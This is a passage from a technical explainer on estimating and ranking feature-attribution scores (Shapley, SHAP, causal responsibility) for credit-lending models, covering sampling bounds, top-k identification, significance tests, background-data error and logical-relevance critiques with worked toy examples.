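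The experiment used ten random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables, with irrelevant variables added to bring each to 12, and covered every possible input. The table shows the results for the 10-variable formulas. The error measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the scores are proportional to the exact responsibilities.

| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
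| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients, which needs the model's gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

The comparison favors B-ReX because only B-ReX estimates responsibility. For the toy lender with a baseline of zeros, the exact Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, while the responsibilities are in the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so even a perfect Shapley estimate would count as an error. The results show that searching in blocks can get close to exact responsibilities for small formulas, but not how well it works with hundreds of features, where the exact values are unavailable.

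In these tests a variable could also be "unassigned", which served as the mask. Most lending models don't accept such a value, so a user would have to choose a substitute, and the scores would depend on that choice, just as baseline Shapley values depend on the chosen baseline.

### Averaging over witness sets

Halpern's definition of an actual cause requires only that some witness set reveals the feature's influence. In probabilistic causal impact (PCI), Urbaniak and colleagues replace this requirement with an average over witness sets, which sampling can estimate.

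The user supplies a causal model, a list of suspected causes and a list of possible witnesses. They also choose how likely each set of suspects and witnesses is to be drawn, how to draw alternative values, and how to score a change in the outcome. Each draw has four steps.

1. Choose some suspects to test and some witnesses to hold fixed, and draw again if a variable is in both sets.
2. Draw new values for the chosen suspects that differ from their actual values.
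3. Run the causal model with the suspects at their actual values, then again with the new values. Hold the witnesses at their actual values in both runs.
4. Give a high score if the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second.

The average score over many draws is the estimate.

The version of the Old Boys' Club Bank that always follows its policy shows the effect of averaging. Suppose each draw changes Alice's gender, her credit or both, with equal probability, and holds the failed-check record fixed half the time. She gets the loan in three quarters of the draws that change her gender. She also gets it in half of the draws that change her credit, but only because her gender changed too. If each draw changes only one feature, she gets the loan in half of the draws that change her gender and in none of those that change her credit.

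Averaging also addresses the complaint that the original definition doesn't distinguish likely causes from unlikely ones. Suppose one person drops a match next to a fuel pump and starts a fire, while another person's match lands on a passing squirrel that then runs to the gas station and starts one. The original definition counts both dropped matches as actual causes because a suitable witness set exists in each case. With PCI, the user can give unlikely circumstances less weight, so the squirrel case scores lower.

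Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, for certain choices of the distributions, PCI is positive exactly when Halpern's definition is satisfied. The one-feature version of Alice's case agrees with this. But the theorem does not give a fast test for actual causes. If only one of the 2²⁰ subsets of 20 possible witnesses reveals the influence, and all subsets are equally likely, the score is at most about one in a million. Sampling will usually return zero, which has a small additive error but wrongly implies that the feature is not a cause.

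In the scaling test, each method had 60 minutes on inexpensive hardware. Exact enumeration of actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables. PCI kept running up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and its attributions were still 85% correct at 89. However, it was safe to search only small witness sets in the test models because if a set revealed a cause, so did every larger set containing it.

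Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't hold in general. The number of samples still has to grow with the sizes of the suspect and witness sets to keep the variance of the estimate fixed, so in their words "the asymptotic cost does not improve". They also have no general way to predict when fewer samples will be enough.

PCI also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under different circumstances, including the steps inside the bank's procedure. Someone who can only query the bank's decisions has no record of the failed check to hold fixed. Without that record fixed, Alice gets the loan only in draws that change both her gender and her credit, and the two features receive the same score.

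## Rankings of features, and errors that more sampling cannot remove

Refused applicants and scientists who receive a list of scores will mostly look at which features come first. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the example of a researcher who uses a model of disease risk to pick the highest-scoring genes for further study and hardly uses the scores themselves. Ranking features correctly can take far fewer queries than estimating their scores accurately if the scores are far apart, and far more if they are close together.

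### The cost of a small gap

If every estimate is within ε of its true score, any two features whose true scores differ by more than 2ε are ranked in the correct order, but closer pairs may be swapped.

In the toy lender, x1 scores 11/24 and x2 scores 1/12, so the gap is 3/8 and half of it is 0.1875. For ε = 0.18 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality with a range of r = 2 and a union bound over the three features requires 4 · ln(120)/(2 · 0.18²), which rounds up to 296 orderings. For n features and a gap g, setting ε to g/2 gives

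m ≥ 2r² · ln(2n/δ) / g².

Halving the gap quadruples the number of orderings. With three features and a gap of 0.01, it is about 383,000.

The bank sees only the estimates, though, not the true gap, so it can be confident of the order only if the estimates differ by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.18, the estimates for x1 and x2 would be in the right order but could be as little as 0.015 apart, which is too close for the bank to tell. To be sure of seeing a large enough difference, it needs an error below a quarter of the true gap. An error of ε = 0.09 is small enough and takes 1,183 orderings.

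Features x2 and x3 have the same true score, so more sampling cannot reveal a correct order, but their estimates will usually differ. After 296 orderings, the estimates differ about 94% of the time, and each feature comes out ahead equally often. Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, observed this with training examples, where sampling gave identical examples different values. They relax the Shapley axioms so that estimates for tied players only have to be close, with high probability, and estimates for unequal players may be in the wrong order only by a small margin. To get the best such guarantee from a fixed number of samples, they always take the next sample for the player whose estimate is noisiest relative to its size.

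### Why comparing scores is hard in general

Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the higher SHAP score, unless NP = RP. This holds even for monotone DNF formulas with at most three features per term, when every feature is a fair coin flip.

The proof shows that a method for comparing scores could also be used to estimate them. It uses a sequence of reference formulas with known scores, each score roughly half the one before. Comparing an unknown score with each known score in turn shows which two it lies between, and their midpoint estimates it with a relative error of at most 90%. The clique argument already ruled out such an estimate for these formulas. The two scores in each comparison come from different formulas, so Arenas and colleagues combine the formulas into one that has two features whose scores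 differ by exactly the same amount.

This doesn't contradict the gap bound, because the gaps can be exponentially small. On a ladder for graphs with 50 nodes, two neighboring rungs near the middle have scores of about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ordering sampling would need about 4 × 10²⁰ orderings to separate them. Ordering sampling runs in polynomial time only when the gap is at least 1 divided by a polynomial in the number of features.

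A bank doesn't need to know which of two features has the higher score when the difference is 0.0000000003. But the theorem rules out a fast method that guarantees a complete ranking for every model, so a practical method must be allowed to leave some pairs unranked.

### Finding the top k features

If a bank reports only the four most important features, it doesn't need to rank the rest. In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) review methods for finding the top features that borrow from multi-armed bandits, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each feature corresponds to a machine, and each sampled marginal contribution to a play.

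The saving comes from ignoring features whose place is already clear. Suppose that 48 of 50 features are clearly in or out of the top four, and either of the other two could be fourth. A full pass through an ordering takes 51 queries, but sampling one marginal contribution for each of the two uncertain features takes four.

SHAP@K, which Kariyappa and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way.

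1. Estimate all scores, with a confidence interval for each, and take the k highest as the provisional top k.
2. Find the feature inside the top k and the feature outside it whose intervals overlap most.
3. Sample more contributions for these two, and update the top k.
4. Stop when no overlap is larger than ε.

With probability 1 − δ, no selected feature then scores more than ε below the true k-th highest score, and no omitted feature scores more than ε above it. This guarantee assumes that the estimates are normally distributed, so it is only approximate for a finite sample.

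Goldwasser and Hooker object that the tolerance ε lets wrong features into the top k, but it also lets the method stop when features are tied. In the toy lender with k = 2, x2 and x3 are tied for second place, so a method that had to separate them could never correctly stop. With the tolerance, either one is an acceptable answer.

Kolpaczki and colleagues add that a ranking depends on the differences between estimates, so errors that raise or lower two estimates together do no harm. If cᵢ and cⱼ are the contributions sampled for two features in the same round, then

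Var(cᵢ − cⱼ) = Var(cᵢ) + Var(cⱼ) − 2 · Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ).

The covariance does not affect the average squared error of the scores, but a positive covariance makes the ranking more reliable. Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS) therefore measures every feature against the same coalition. It picks a size from 0 to n with equal probability and a random coalition S of that size. It then evaluates S and the n coalitions that differ from S by one feature. These n + 1 evaluations give each feature one contribution, and the estimates are unbiased.

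Suppose the lender refuses only applicants with all 50 warning signs, and the baseline has none. Each pass of ordering sampling credits 1 to whichever feature comes last and 0 to the others, while CMCS credits 1 to all 50 features at once when it draws the full coalition. For the same number of evaluations, the variance of the difference between two features' estimated scores is 51 times smaller with CMCS than with ordering sampling.

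The covariance isn't always positive. In the toy lender, x1 contributes least when x2 contributes most, so the difference between their contributions has 1.5 times as much variance when they share a coalition as when their coalitions are drawn separately. CMCS uses four evaluations per round instead of six, which exactly cancels this disadvantage. Kolpaczki and colleagues found in experiments that the methods that best estimated all the scores were not necessarily the best at finding the top k, and vice versa.

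### Testing whether a ranking is real

Goldwasser and Hooker test whether a ranking is correct, using the estimates and their standard errors. They first test the top feature against each of the others, with p-values that account for its having been chosen because it came first. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, this usually amounts to checking whether the two estimates differ by at least 1.96 standard errors of their difference, for an error rate of 5%. If the top feature passes, they test the second feature against everything below it, and continue down the ranking until a test fails. The places verified by then are all correct with 95% confidence. A similar test checks the top k features as a set, without regard to order.

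For two features with a gap g and contributions of variance σ₁² and σ₂², the number of contributions needed for each feature is about

(1.96/g)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²).

For x1 and x2 in the toy lender, the formula gives only nine draws. That is too few to trust the normal approximation, since there is a 46% chance that all nine contributions of x2 are zero. With the same variances and a gap of 0.01, the formula gives about 12,500 draws, a thirtieth of what Hoeffding's inequality requires. The approximation is much safer with that many draws.

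The tests assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. KernelSHAP violates the first assumption because it uses the same coalitions for every feature, but in experiments the tests still held. Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five datasets with 12 to 30 features, picked 30 inputs from each, and estimated the scores of each input 50 times. In all 60 combinations of dataset, method and error rate, no input had more errors than the test allowed. (They took the most common ranking in the 50 runs as the correct one.)

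The tests often verified very little. On the German credit data, with an error rate of 5%, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants.

A failed test can be rerun with more samples, but repeated tests raise the chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms for this problem.

- SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test, which compares how well the data fit a real gap and no gap, and demands stronger evidence than a one-time test.
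- StableSHAP discards the data for the two features it could not separate, calculates a new sample size and starts again with those two.

StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP can both still wrongly rank one tied feature above another. StableSHAP makes its tests independent by discarding the data from earlier ones, but each new test of two tied features is another chance to separate them wrongly. SPRT-SHAP compares "no gap" with whichever gap fits the data best, and when two features are tied, this comparison will cross any fixed threshold if sampling continues long enough. Capping the number of samples limits both risks.

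In the experiments, StableSHAP's error rate reached the permitted 10% or 20% on some inputs but never exceeded it. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, but it failed to establish the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings.

### A limited table of background data

These guarantees concern the distance between an estimate and the exact score for a given value function. If the value function itself is wrong, more samples only bring the estimate closer to an incorrect score.

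Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, state this as a bound with two parts. They use Shapley values to rank the sentences that a search system passes to a language model, and a small neural network approximates the value function. If the values lie between 0 and B and the network is never off by more than η, then after m orderings, with probability 1 − δ, every score is within

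B · √(2 ln(2n/δ)/m) + 2η

of its true value. For 20 features, B = 1, η = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.11 after 5,348 orderings and still 0.064 after a million.

In feature scores, an error that more sampling cannot remove usually comes from the background data. An interventional score computed from a table is the average of the baseline scores for its rows. If those rows are random draws from the population, even the table's exact score is only a sample average, and its error shrinks as rows are added.

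In the toy lender, the baseline score of x1 is 0 for half the population, 2/3 for an eighth and 1 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.47. A bank that uses 100 past applicants as its background will typically be off by about 0.047 for x1, even if it computes the table's scores exactly. With 10,000 rows, the typical error falls to 0.005. Drawing a new row from the full table for every ordering takes no extra computation, so there is little reason to fix a small background set when sampling orderings.

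More rows don't help if they come from the wrong population. Suppose 90% of the people in the table have many recent credit inquiries, compared with 50% of all applicants. The score of x1, recent inquiries, falls from 0.458 to 0.092, and the scores of x2 and x3 each rise from 0.083 to 0.117, so x1 goes from the most important feature to the least important. If the bank's table contains only people it refused, every score is zero, because this applicant's output equals the average.

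### Intervals for an unknown population

Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), ask how much the scores can change if one knows the population only roughly. They assume features that are 0 or 1 and independent of each other, so the distribution is just a list of probabilities. The SHAP score is then a polynomial in these probabilities. For applicant (1,1,1) in the toy lender, with pᵢ as the probability that feature i equals 1,

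φ₁ = (1 − p₁)(2 + p₂ + p₃ − p₂p₃)/3,

φ₂ = φ₃ = (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 + 2p₁)/6.

If each probability lies somewhere in a range, each score lies in an interval.

| Each probability is | x1 | x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.083 |
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.352 to 0.568 | 0.048 to 0.132 |
| between 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.084 to 0.698 | 0.003 to 0.229 |

In the second row, x1 comes first whatever the true probabilities are. In the third row, it can come last.

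No probability is squared in these polynomials, so the score is linear in each probability when the others are fixed. The highest and lowest scores therefore occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With three features there are eight such combinations of endpoints to check, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵.

Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether the score can exceed a given threshold is NP-complete, so there is probably no shortcut. This holds even for decision trees, whose scores are easy to compute for any single distribution. The proof reduces from the problem of finding a small set of nodes in a graph that touches every connection. Each corner represents a set of nodes, and the tree is built so that the score passes the threshold only at corners whose sets are small and touch every connection. It is also NP-complete to decide whether a feature's score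 can change sign, and coNP-complete to decide whether one feature always scores at least as high as another.

The intervals for two scores can overlap even when their order cannot change, because both scores depend on the same probabilities. The order can change only if the difference between the two polynomials can change sign, and this difference also has its extremes at the corners.

They tested this on California housing data, with eight features reduced to 0 or 1 and a decision tree that predicts whether prices are above average. They estimated each probability from five samples of the data and took one standard deviation on either side of the median as its range. For one prediction, with samples of 0.4% of the data, median income and closeness to the ocean were clearly the top two features. Closeness to the ocean ranked first at 252 of the 256 corners, and median income ranked first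 at the other four. With samples of 6.4% of the data, the order was certain.

With samples of 12.8%, the complete ranking still depended on the distribution for ten of the 20 predictions they examined. With samples of 6.4%, the top three were uncertain for four of the predictions. These figures come from exact scores, so sampling error would add to the uncertainty. The ranges have no stated confidence level and do not account for dependence between features, though latitude and longitude are surely dependent in California.

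### When the exact score seems to mislead

A SHAP score may not measure what its reader expects, even when the population is known and the score is computed exactly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that, for some classifiers, exact scores rank features with no influence on a prediction above the features with the most influence.

They define influence through logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set loses that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

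To illustrate the conflict, suppose a lender gives each applicant a risk grade that depends on two features, each an independent fair coin flip.

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 4 |
| x1 = 1 | 3 | 3 |

An applicant with x1 = x2 = 1 gets grade 3. Her value of x1 guarantees this grade by itself, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. The average grade is 2.5, and it becomes 3 if we fix x1, 3.5 if we fix x2, and 3 if we fix both. The SHAP score is therefore (1/2)(0.5) + (1/2)(−0.5) = 0 for x1 and (1/2)(1) + (1/2)(0) = 1/2 for x2, which ranks the irrelevant feature above the relevant one.

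Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and keep Shapley's averaging. They propose several replacements, and their definitions suggest two natural ones.

The first replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the applicant's output and 0 if it doesn't, then takes the expectation as usual. In the example, x1 now scores 1/2 and x2 scores 0. This takes no more queries than ordinary SHAP, and all the sampling guarantees still apply. But it changes nothing for a 0/1 model and a refused applicant, because the output is already 1 when it matches the applicant's and 0 when it doesn't. For the toy lender's applicant (1,1,0), x3 would still score −1/12, even though it is irrelevant because the other two features guarantee the refusal.

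The second sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. Applicant (1,1,0) then gets 1/2 for x1, 1/2 for x2 and 0 for x3. An irrelevant feature always scores zero, because adding it to a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction never produces one that does.

The second requires much more computation. Checking a guarantee means ruling out every exception, which is coNP-complete for formulas in general. It is easy for a decision tree, because one only has to check the leaves that the fixed features still allow. With query access alone, it can take exponentially many queries, as can the search for contingency sets. Létoffé and colleagues identify families of classifiers for which their corrected scores are tractable, and describe a simple change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems with negligible extra computation.

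A defender of SHAP can reply, as with the Old Boys' Club Bank, that its scores are meant to explain something different, namely how this applicant's output came to differ from the average. In the example, learning x1 raises the expected grade by 0.5 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.5 if x2 is known, so its net effect really is zero. Logical relevance ignores how much or how often a feature matters. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with x1 = 0 and refuses everyone with x1 = 1, except those whose other 49 features are all the opposite of the applicant's. Fixing x1 and any one of the 49 at the applicant's values rules out the exception, so all 49 are relevant, although each matters only because of one possible applicant in 10¹⁵.

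The reply is correct about what the number means, but it doesn't help an applicant who reads a score of zero as "this feature had no effect". She would conclude that x1 didn't matter and try to improve x2, which would leave her grade at 3.

### What to report with an estimated score

A reader can't interpret an estimated score without knowing the value function, the background data, ε, δ and the number of queries. The value function and the background data determine which exact score the estimate approximates, and the other three describe how close it is likely to be. Anyone reporting ε and δ should also state whether they apply to each score separately or to all of them at once.

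For the toy lender, a complete report could read as follows.

- **Scores:** x1 0.45, x2 0.09, x3 0.08, for the decision to refuse applicant (1,1,1).
- **Value function:** interventional, with missing features drawn jointly from the background population.
- **Background data:** a fresh random applicant for each ordering, from a population in which each feature is an independent fair coin flip.
- **Error:** all three scores are within ε = 0.09 of their exact values, with failure probability δ = 0.05.
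- **Queries:** 4,732, from 1,183 orderings.
- **Ranking:** x1 is first. The order of x2 and x3 is undetermined.
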